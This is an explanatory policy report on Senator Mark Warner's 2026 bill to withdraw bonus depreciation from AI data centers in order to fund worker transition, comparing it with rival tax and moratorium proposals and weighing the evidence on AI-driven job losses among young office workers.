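# Mark Warner's proposal to tax AI data centers to offset AI job losses

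## The proposal and the background it needs

In March 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed a tax on AI data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies develop and run artificial intelligence. The money would go to workers and communities that AI had hurt. On July 21 Warner turned the idea into a Senate bill, S.5055, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (the fund bill). It would take a federal tax break away from AI data centers for five years and put the resulting revenue into a National Workforce Transition Fund, which would pay for training and other help for people who have to change jobs.

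Warner invested in telecommunications companies before entering politics and is now vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He calls himself an optimist about AI in the long run, but he made the proposal because he is worried about the next few years. *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI* (Egitto, 2026) reports that in February, at the opening of a cybersecurity company's office in Arlington, he predicted "economic disruption unlike anything we've seen" over the next two to seven years, with early-career professionals among the first affected. By late March, he was saying the disruption would be "exponentially bigger" than he had thought a few months earlier.

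### A tax instead of a halt

That last remark came at the AI+DC Summit, a half-day event that Axios held in Washington on March 25. Dina Powell McCormick of Meta told the audience that the country would need 500,000 electricians within two years to build AI infrastructure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, discussed a promise by the big technology companies to supply their own power for new data centers. Axios (2026) reported that Warner put unemployment among recent college graduates at 9 percent and offered to bet anybody in the room that it would reach 30 or 35 percent before 2028. His prediction had no model behind it, but it shows how large a problem he had in mind. He also warned AI executives that they would face "the left and the right's pitchforks" if they did not grasp how much their products scared people, according to Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear*.

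On the same day, Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers. *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described it as the first of its kind. Sanders's Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S.4214, would freeze new construction and upgrades to existing sites from the day it became law. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

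The freeze would end only when Congress passed further laws, including one that expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to provide for federal review of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. Data centers built afterward could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change, or receive government subsidies. Their jobs would have to be union jobs, and the surrounding communities could refuse them.

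An interviewer asked Warner about a moratorium on AI data centers as a way to ease the transition to AI. "That would be idiocy," he answered, adding that it "simply means China is going to move quicker" (Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*). S.4214 would address this concern by forbidding the export of chips and computers for AI use to any country without comparable laws. But a country could still fill data centers with hardware it makes itself, so Warner's objection partly stands. Three weeks later, at another Washington conference, he conceded that he probably shouldn't have used the word "idiocy", but he also argued against a moratorium on the grounds that the tools are already out in the world and nobody can put "the genie back in the bottle" (Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire' moment*, 2026).

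Warner and Sanders have more similar goals than the insult suggests, since both want the industry's gains to reach workers. The ban on subsidies in S.4214 would also, on a natural reading, rule out the tax break that Warner's bill suspends. The two senators disagree about whether data center construction should continue in the meantime.

It is unclear how far Warner had worked out the tax in March. Axios's reports from the summit cover the moratorium, the wager on graduates and the public mood, but not a tax. His closest statement to a tax proposal is an undated campaign post from mid-2026, in which he wrote that tech companies have to help the country through the transition "and, most importantly, help pay for it." He named who should pay and what for, but he did not settle what would be taxed, how much or for how long until July.

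### Data centers and Virginia

A data center houses servers, which are computers that store data and do work for other computers over a network, along with the power supply, cooling and fiber-optic lines the servers need. Fifteen years ago, nearly all of that work was ordinary computing, such as websites, email and company records. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* (2026) describes the shift since then toward AI. AI work relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and use a lot of electricity. Warner's bills define an AI data center as a facility dedicated to computing equipment, with at least one GPU and at least 20 percent of the facility used to develop or operate AI.

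Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else. The area has been a technology hub since the internet began, and by January 2023 it had more data centers than the next five largest American markets combined, according to a trade group cited by Fortune (2023). SWVA Today, a Virginia news site, credits the growth to the state's telecommunications lines, tax breaks, workforce and welcoming officials. Local governments benefited financially. In Loudoun County, a Washington suburb of more than 400,000 people, data centers were paying for over 30 percent of the general fund budget.

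Residents, however, object to the power the sites consume and to living next to them, and in the Richmond area their complaints have led developers to withdraw some plans. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* reported that by July 2026 state lawmakers were considering repealing Virginia's long-running tax exemption for data centers, and that pressure for a moratorium was growing. Warner was then running for reelection and had made AI a defining issue of the race. Halting construction would threaten an industry that Virginia counties rely on for revenue, but leaving the industry alone would please few of the people who live beside it. Making the companies pay while they keep building has an obvious appeal for a senator in that position.

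The bill he eventually wrote does little for those neighbors, however, and would give a county nothing for hosting a data center. In March the money was meant for communities as well as workers. The fund bill allows four uses: better labor market data, help for workers, help for employers that keep or redeploy workers, and pilot programs.

### From March to July

Warner had been introducing bills about AI and work since the previous autumn, mostly to find out what was happening. In November 2025 he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed that large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI. A December bill would give employers a tax credit for training their workers. In March he and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed an Economy of the Future Commission to draw up a long-term strategy.

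On April 30, Warner and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, also introduced the Workforce Transparency Act, which would let companies voluntarily give the Department of Labor data on how people use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, according to Warner's office (*Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, 2026). Their support committed them to little, since participation was voluntary and the bill didn't require them to pay anything.

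In June, Warner joined other Democrats in backing the Power for the People Act, which deals with data centers' demands on the electric grid. The bill would reward data centers for bringing their own generation and batteries, according to a June 2 release from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). It addresses electricity bills and provides no money for displaced workers.

The two lines of work, on jobs and on data centers, met on July 21, when Warner presented "A Framework for America's AI Future." It contains six new bills under four headings, which Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) lists:

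- **Infrastructure:** a bill on data centers' tax treatment and their use of electricity and water.
- **Competition and safety:** one bill giving consumers' AI agents secure access to large online platforms, and another against AI-generated sexual abuse material.
- **Workforce:** the fund bill, and a bill to speed students into doctoral programs in science and technology.
- **National security:** mandatory government testing of the most advanced AI models before release.

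Both the infrastructure bill and the fund bill change the same tax break.

### The tax break at issue

A company pays income tax on its profit, which is roughly its revenue minus its costs. It deducts wages and electricity in the year it pays for them. If a machine lasts for several years, the company normally deducts part of its price each year over a period set by tax law, which is called depreciation. Bonus depreciation lets the company deduct all or most of the price in the year the machine goes into use. When the deductible share is 100 percent, this is also called full expensing. The share had been shrinking in steps until the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, restored it to 100 percent retroactive to January 2025, as the accounting firm BDO explains in *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*.

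Suppose a profitable company buys $100,000 worth of servers and pays the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate. With bonus depreciation, it deducts the full $100,000 at once and saves $21,000 in tax that year. Without it, the company spreads the deduction over several years. Assuming five equal deductions (the real schedule allows more in the early years), it deducts $20,000 and saves $4,200 a year, which also totals $21,000. Losing the break therefore costs the company $16,800 in the first year, but it recovers that amount over the next four and permanently loses only the use of the money in the meantime.

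The fund bill works entirely through this change in timing. It withdraws a tax break rather than adding a new tax, such as one on chips, electricity use or chatbot queries. Warner drew this distinction in the bill's purpose clause, which describes a funding mechanism tied to AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly." A company opening a large facility would still owe more that year than under current law, so it could fairly see the change as a tax. But the change would burden the company much less than a permanent charge of the same headline amount.

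Warner could not simply combine his idea with Sanders's, because bonus depreciation applies to equipment as companies put it into use. If construction and upgrades stopped, there would be few new purchases on which to deny the tax break, and the Fund would have little to spend.

Warner defends targeting this particular tax break as a matter of balance. *A Framework for America's AI Future*, from Sen. Mark Warner's office, argues that because federal tax policy already helps pay for the machines, federal policy should also help the people whose work the machines change. It says the goal is not to slow innovation or discourage companies from adopting AI, and it describes the Fund as temporary. Warner also used a five-year period when he told the Senate that AI's disruption would be "beyond jaw-dropping." One supporter praised the bill as "pragmatic, sensible, and time-bound" in a collection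 of endorsements from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026).

### Two bills that news reports run together

The infrastructure bill in the July package is S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*. It would also deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers, except those with a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a rating system for environmentally responsible buildings. Data center operators would have to report their electricity and water use to the states, and developers would have to file estimates at least 180 days before opening. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the results each year and could fine companies that fail to report or report falsely. The bill would not create a fund for workers.

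| | Fund bill (S.5055) | Disclosure bill (S.5054) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus depreciation for AI data centers | None for five years | Only with LEED Gold or Platinum |
| Use of the revenue | National Workforce Transition Fund | No fund for workers |
| Main purpose | Help workers through job changes | Cut and disclose energy and water use |
| Endorsements Warner announced | Workforce specialists at two think tanks | Three environmental groups |

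The two bills are easy to confuse. ARLnow, a local news site in Arlington, described the LEED condition and then wrote that Warner had "also proposed a bill to allocate revenue generated by the bonus depreciation limits," which sounds as though revenue from the first bill goes into the second bill's Fund. The Tax Foundation, a research group, criticizes Warner's approach as complicated and arbitrary, and identifies his proposal as the disclosure bill. Its objection to singling out one kind of investment also applies to the fund bill, but anyone citing the group on the worker fund should know that it was discussing the disclosure bill.

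In his floor speech, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), Warner listed what the Fund would buy without mentioning where its money would come from. He brought up the data center tax break only when describing the disclosure bill, where he asked for conditions on the tax break.

The two approaches also conflict. A company that spends extra to earn a Platinum certificate would keep its write-off under the disclosure bill but lose it for five years under the fund bill. If Congress passed both as Warner's office summarizes them, the certificate would bring no federal tax benefit for those five years. The framework summary does not explain how the two rules would work together. Anyone combining the bills would have to choose between using the tax break to change how companies build and using it to raise money, because a data center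 that qualifies for the exception pays nothing extra into the Fund.

### The training system the money would enter

The federal government pays for local job training mainly through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, or WIOA. The Department of Labor sends money to the states by formula, and the states pass much of it on to local workforce boards, where business representatives hold a majority. The boards oversee career centers open to anyone looking for work. Staff help with job searches, and some visitors get an individual training account, which works like a voucher for a course from an approved school or company. The law provides separate money for "dislocated workers", who are broadly people who have lost a job and are unlikely to return to the same line of work.

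The fund bill would replace title III of this law with the new Fund and borrow many of the law's definitions. This choice is somewhat surprising, because Warner told the Semafor conference in April that if the government responded to AI with a traditional training program, "we're going to screw it up." He suggested, partly to provoke, that the government might pay college freshmen to switch from business to nursing. In his own framework, he describes existing federal workforce programs as short of money and often lacking in flexibility and data. The bill allows experiments, but local boards already know much of what it would finance, including the training accounts.

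The fund bill differs more clearly from the older law in whom it covers. People usually qualify for WIOA's dislocated-worker programs by losing a job, but Warner worried in March about graduates who might never get a first one. The bill therefore defines "worker" to include students and gives priority for help to several groups, including recent graduates who face a poor hiring market.

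## Establishing whether AI is costing jobs

Warner has argued for a tax to offset AI job losses mainly by forecasting those losses. In July he told Virginia reporters that AI would displace many people in traditional white-collar fields over the next two to five years (Belmore, 2026, *Warner unveils AI legislative package*). He feared that jobs in "traditional finance or traditional corporate" work would no longer exist for people who had planned careers in them, but thought plumbers, electricians and others who build data centers would probably gain. He also wanted the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate, to count jobs that employers never offer because of automation, since he expected much of the change to take that form.

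Warner put no number on the white-collar losses, and numerical forecasts differ widely. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic. The headline possibility is the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. A scenario from J.P. Morgan's wealth management arm puts 24 million knowledge jobs at risk worldwide over five years, about 16 million of them American if two-thirds of the effect fell on the United States. But the bank thinks AI is more likely to change the tasks people do at work, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years*.

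In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Their forecast does not closely match Warner's, because they expect more than 70 percent of the declining employment to be in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transportation. A fund for clerks and drivers would need to offer quite different training from one for would-be bankers.

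So far, AI has shrunk fewer workforces than employers expected. In a McKinsey survey about a year ago, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In this year's survey, 14 percent said that it had, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*. This doesn't refute Warner, whose prediction runs to 2031, but it is a reason to look at what has already happened.

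### What layoff counts miss

Layoffs are the easiest losses to count. When Warner introduced his data bill in April, his office quoted the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, as saying that more than 100,000 Americans had already lost their jobs in AI-driven layoffs. Totals like this can be too high because they usually depend on the reasons companies give, and a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that it hired too many people. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that some supposed AI layoffs seem to reflect pandemic-era over-hiring or a wish to free up cash for AI investments.

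It can also be far too low. Suppose an accounting firm normally hires 100 graduates a year to replace people who leave or move up, and AI lets it manage with 60. Nobody loses a job and the firm announces nothing. The other 40 graduates may take worse jobs, stay in school or keep searching, and the unemployment rate counts only those still searching. Most of the 40 have too little work history to claim unemployment insurance, so they don't appear in claims data either. None of them could prove that they would have been among the 100. Human resources executives see this kind of change more than layoffs, according to SIEPR, with companies merging roles and avoiding hiring where AI can do many of the tasks.

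Counts of entry-level job postings can also mislead, because they may include jobs that no recent graduate is qualified to fill. The accounting firm PwC analyzed more than a billion postings and found that entry-level jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly ask for skills that employers used to expect of senior staff (Fortune, 2026).

To measure jobs that employers never offered, a researcher has to estimate how many there would have been without AI. The main studies reach different results partly because their methods for making that estimate vary.

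### Payroll records of young workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), a paper by three Stanford economists that was first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million workers. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compare employment in those groups by age.

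Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations ended up with 89 young workers for every 100 they started with, 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

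About half of this 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent over the period, and employment across all ages grew by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The economists say they find no economy-wide displacement.

Their results do support Warner's point about positions never offered. After 2022, young workers left or lost jobs less often, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. But hiring in the highly exposed occupations fell behind hiring in the least exposed. Layoffs may still matter in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers.

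The economists also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic's data on its Claude models. In some occupations users mostly hand whole tasks to the model, and in others they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young people's employment fell where the first kind of use was common, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in that use. There was no such decline where the second kind was common, and employment among workers over 40 grew slightly there. This is the paper's best reason to suspect AI in particular, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously follow that pattern.

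The gap is also widening. It was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. Earlier versions of the paper led with figures of 13 and 16 percent, but those were adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they aren't directly comparable with the current 19 percent.

### What else could explain the gap

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. To test whether rates explain the gap in young workers' employment growth, the Stanford economists compared the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The gap was about 18 percentage points both before and after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The test is imperfect because the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

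Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but excluding technology firms or computer occupations from the sample changes the results little. Remote work could also hurt beginners, who are harder to train from a distance. Adjusting for remote work barely reduces the gap in the ADP records. However, Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent AI effect.

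Adjusting for education weakens the result the most. When the economists account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. AI may be best at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else may have hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It isn't possible to tell from the payroll data which explanation is right, so the estimate should be given as a range.

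Over-hiring also explains part of the decline, but probably not all of it. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points undid the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterward.

A broader hiring freeze remains a serious rival explanation. Employers have hired and fired less since 2022, which hurts people who need a first job more than people who already have one. Marketplace's *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling* (2026) reported in early December that more than a quarter of unemployed people had been looking for at least six months, the highest share since 2021. Yet forecasters expected the November unemployment rate to hold at 4.1 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the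 gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and unexposed occupations differ less in how much they depend on new entrants.

The size of the gap nationwide is less clear. ADP's clients tend to be large firms, and its sample has a larger share of AI-exposed jobs than the economy does. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where the exposed occupations did comparatively well in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights responses may explain some of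 the difference.

Government payroll data give the pattern some independent support. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found lower early-career employment and fewer early-career hires in industries more exposed to AI, across most sectors. Hiring dropped right after ChatGPT's release, but some of Tucker's tests also point to shifts that began around the start of the pandemic. The hiring rate had mostly recovered by early 2025 because it is measured against the number of young employees, which had shrunk. Officials running a program that relied on the hiring rate could have concluded then that the problem was over.

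### Studies that find little or no effect

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked more broadly at whether the mix of occupations across the whole labor market had changed unusually since ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. In an article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, the researchers reported broad stability over the 33 months to about August 2025.

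This finding is compatible with the Stanford one. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among those workers comes to about 1 percent of all employment in the sample. A change that small would be hard to see in the occupational mix of the entire workforce, especially when older workers in the same occupations are doing well. The Yale result is good evidence against mass displacement up to 2025, but weak evidence about graduates.

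In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo also found no detectable effect on employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on where people actually use Claude. They did find that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the heavily exposed occupations, and that the lowest earners fared worst. They estimated the cost at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each.

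If that is right, Warner's Fund would miss much of the harm, since a training course does little for people who keep their jobs at lower pay. Another plausible explanation is that low-paid workers got unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and those raises were likely to slow anyway. The Stanford economists found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

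Individual companies do seem to be replacing labor with AI. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, found that the firms most exposed to AI cut labor spending by about a dollar for every three cents they spent on it. Stevens warns against reading this as an economy-wide loss, because demand for people who deploy and maintain AI systems could grow faster than AI replaces other work.

Economists at the bank RBC argue that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity, or output per hour of work, should be much higher. The spread of computers and the internet raised productivity growth above 3 percent a year, but the latest quarterly figure they had was an annual rate of 0.8 percent. They think it is too early to blame AI for a lasting break from earlier employment trends, although they find the sharpest departures in finance, insurance and information services, which are among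 the fields Warner worries about.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest recent estimate appeared in November 2026, after Warner had introduced his bills. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, published it in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with the nonprofit RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report its main finding that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued its 2005 to 2019 trend. The researchers attributed the gap to people whom employers never hired, writing that "the missing workers aren't being laid off."

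White-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Unlike that 700,000, the 1.5 million figure depends on an assumption, because it includes jobs that would exist only if the old trend had continued.

The estimate's reliance on the 2005 to 2019 growth trend is a weakness, because the 1.5 million includes any departure from that trend, whatever the cause. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. Slower population growth or work moving abroad could also contribute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues remove shocks that hit both exposed and less exposed occupations by comparing the two groups in the same years, which a single national trend line doesn't allow.

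The report's figures on job postings come closer to isolating AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year ending June 2026, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. The decline is noticeable but much smaller than one might expect from the 1.5 million figure.

RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, founded it with more than $500 million to develop training and incentives for workers in an AI economy. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners. A training organization benefits when people take displacement seriously, and technology companies may prefer a training program to other remedies.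 A senator who cites RAISE US's numbers in a hearing should expect questions about these interests, although they don't make the numbers wrong.

Monthly jobs reports may also complicate the case that AI is costing jobs. The economy added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, including about 70,000 in professional and business services, a largely white-collar sector, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). One good month cannot close a gap of 1.5 million, but several in a row would suggest that employers had been waiting out a slow period.

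### Where the affected workers live

People with degrees are more likely to work in the fields at issue. In 2026, about 63 percent of employed college graduates aged 22 to 27 were in professional, management, business or financial occupations, compared with 17 percent of people the same age without a degree, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. These shares are only a rough guide to exposure, because professional jobs include nursing and teaching. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women also work in more exposed occupations than men at every age. The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs also appears in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers as old as 30.

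Data centers are a poor guide to where these people live. In the ADP records, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell in every region between November 2022 and June 2026:

| Region | Change in employment, ages 22–25, most exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| West | −21% |
| Northeast | −13% |
| Midwest | −9% |
| South | −7% |

Virginia, which has many data centers, is in the Census Bureau's South region, where the decline was smallest. Figures for such a large region are a poor guide to any one county, and northern Virginia has plenty of office workers. But the decline was also steeper, at about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. People can use an AI model anywhere with an internet connection, so if a bank in New York hires fewer analysts because of AI, the servers it relies on may well be in Virginia.

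Money meant to help displaced workers has to go where those workers are. Paying communities that host data centers may be fair compensation for noise and strained power grids, but that would be a separate program with different recipients.

### Warner's bills to improve the data

Warner has two bills that would help the government understand AI's effect on jobs before or while it spends money to offset losses. The more specific is the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, S.4476, his April bill with Budd on voluntary reporting of AI use. AI companies and their large customers could break their figures down by type of task, by state or metropolitan area and by age group, and show changes over time. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, and a company's first submission could include two years of past data. The Department of Labor would publish the combined results in an online database,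 without naming the companies, and report to Congress every year.

Federal agencies could not hold a company's decision not to participate against it. Participating companies could not submit anything their customer contracts forbid them to disclose. The government could go to court only over a knowing and willful misrepresentation. These terms could make the bill less useful, because the companies with the most to hide could decline to report, and nobody could tell how well the published data represent the companies that did not report.

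Even with full participation, the database would cover AI use, not employment. It could show that accountants in Ohio use AI more than they did last year, but not how many accountants Ohio firms decided not to hire. Researchers would have to combine it with payroll or survey data, much as the Stanford economists did with Anthropic's figures.

A less prominent provision, which may be more useful, would set up a working group to improve public labor market data that combine age with occupation, in order to learn how AI affects people early in their careers. The government's monthly household survey has too few young respondents in each occupation to give reliable answers, which is why so much of the debate rests on one private company's payroll records. Brynjolfsson, who knows those limits firsthand, supports the bill. However, the bill gives the working group no deadline or dedicated funding,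 both of which a drafter could add.

The other bill is the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which Warner proposed with Rounds in March. Drawing up a strategy comes after measuring AI's effect on jobs. A commission can weigh the studies above and recommend a response, but it would need better data to resolve their conflicting findings.

Warner's bill from the previous November on AI-related layoffs has one advantage over both in that it would make reporting mandatory. For the jobs that worry him most, the most useful addition would be a regular count of entry-level hires by occupation. Employers could report this without deciding whether AI had caused any change in hiring.

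### How many people to plan for

Nobody has a reliable national count of people who have lost jobs to AI. Estimates vary widely even for the group with the best evidence. For every million 22- to 25-year-olds who worked in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI in late 2022, the ADP gap corresponds to about 180,000 missing jobs by the middle of 2026. Adjusting for education reduces that to about 90,000. The national household survey implies only about 20,000, though that estimate stops in 2024, when the ADP figure was also lower.

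A drafter can reasonably assume that AI has so far harmed mostly people starting out in office work, by reducing the number of openings. A program limited to people who had been laid off would exclude many of them. A drafter can also safely assume that most workers in exposed occupations still have jobs, so there is no case yet for budgeting for mass unemployment.

The 1.5 million figure counts missing jobs, whatever the cause, and many of the people who would have filled them are working elsewhere, so it should not be used as the expected number of applicants. Far more people could qualify for help than AI has harmed, because the fund bill does not require workers to prove that they lost a job because of AI. The number who qualify needs a separate estimate, which depends mainly on how Congress writes the eligibility rules.

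The evidence through 2026 also does not show whether Warner's forecast for the next five years is right. The Stanford gap grew by about four percentage points in a year, which is a reason to prepare, but projecting that growth to 2031 would have the same weakness as the missing-jobs estimate. A safer design would let spending rise or fall with a published measure, such as young people's employment in exposed occupations compared with other occupations. Congress would have to choose the measure before either side knew which way it would move.

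## Choosing whom to charge

Warner considered charging chip makers, large AI developers, or heavy users of AI such as financial firms, but chose data centers partly because they were "the easiest place to extract the pound of flesh," according to Blockport's *Sen. Mark Warner floats data center tax for worker retraining*. At that stage he wanted to spend the money on training near new facilities, but the fund bill does not require this.

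Convenience matters in tax law because a tax that companies can easily avoid or dispute raises little money. A drafter also has to consider whether the payer could move abroad, how closely it is connected to job losses, and whether it would bear the tax itself or pass it on.

### Five possible payers

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), a paper from a Vanderbilt University policy center, sorts the options by who would pay. Chip makers are the easiest group to identify, since only a few companies design advanced AI chips. But a tax on their American sales would miss chips that go straight to foreign data centers, and a tax on all their sales would put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. The link between chip sales and job losses is also indirect. Ramzanali lists data center operators among those who would pay chip taxes, so a chip tax may largely be a data center tax collected one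 step earlier.

AI developers are closer to the harm, but the leading ones have no profits to tax. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. In June, Sanders proposed a way to avoid this problem, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S.4825. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), it would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and give the government half of each company. A tax on developers would still miss some AI use, because a business can download a free model and run it on its own machines.

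Employers that replace staff with AI have the most direct connection to the harm, but nobody can reliably identify them. Under a layoff tax, one of the options on Ramzanali's list, a firm that hires fewer graduates would owe nothing. A new firm that used AI from the start would owe nothing either, while an older competitor that shrank would pay. Companies might also hire fewer people because they could be taxed for laying them off later, which would hurt the graduates Warner worries about.

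A tax on users would fall on a bank that is hiring fewer junior analysts, but also on a nurse checking a drug interaction. The decline in young people's employment is concentrated in jobs where users hand whole tasks to AI. A tax on metered computing couldn't easily target that kind of use, because getting help with a task can take just as much computing as handing it over.

A data center is easy to identify for tax purposes because it has a building permit, a grid connection and an owner on record. It can't be moved abroad once it is running, although a company can build the next one elsewhere. But data centers are only weakly connected to job losses. One building may run a bank's document software, a hospital's imaging model and a video service, and some of its customers may be abroad. An American employer could also replace staff with a model running in Canada, and nobody would owe the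 tax. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that neither Warner's plan nor its main Democratic rival covers foreign data centers.

AI data centers are harder to identify than data centers in general. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation object that Warner doesn't explain how to measure his 20 percent threshold. If AI servers took up 15 percent of a building's floor space but used 40 percent of its electricity, the owner and the tax authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the building qualified.

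### Wyden's tax on data center revenue

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the tax-writing Senate Finance Committee, wants to charge the same payer as Warner, but every year. The first version of his proposal was an August 6 white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*.

The staff proposed to deny new data centers bonus depreciation and money from Opportunity Zone funds, whose investors get tax relief for investing in low-income areas. Rent from new data centers would also lose the favorable tax treatment it gets when received by real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and generally owe no corporate tax on income they pay out to shareholders. Data center operators would owe a gross receipts tax at a "low single-digit rate", which would provide steady revenue.

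The staff would charge whoever runs the facility and can sell its services, even if someone else owns the building. The tax would apply whether or not the facility does AI work. This avoids Warner's 20 percent test, but a data center used for ordinary websites and company records could owe the tax too.

Small IT departments that serve only their own company's staff would be exempt, as would internet infrastructure. Small local operators would also be exempt unless they sell to a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs data centers on an enormous scale. For all but the largest companies, the tax would fall in proportion to the share of equipment, by value, that dates from before 2024. An operator with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would owe 20 percent less.

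A company that runs AI on its own machines is harder to tax because it doesn't bill itself and so has no receipts. The staff would calculate a minimum taxable amount by adding up the facility's rent, wages, electricity and part of the price of its buildings and equipment, then applying a profit markup typical of the technology industry. If the costs came to $400 million and the markup was 20 percent, the company would owe tax on at least $480 million, or $19.2 million at a 4 percent rate, even with no outside customers.

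The staff suggested applying this minimum to operators with more than $25 billion in data center assets. It would also apply to any facility that provides more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centers, so a big AI company couldn't avoid the minimum by renting computers instead of owning them.

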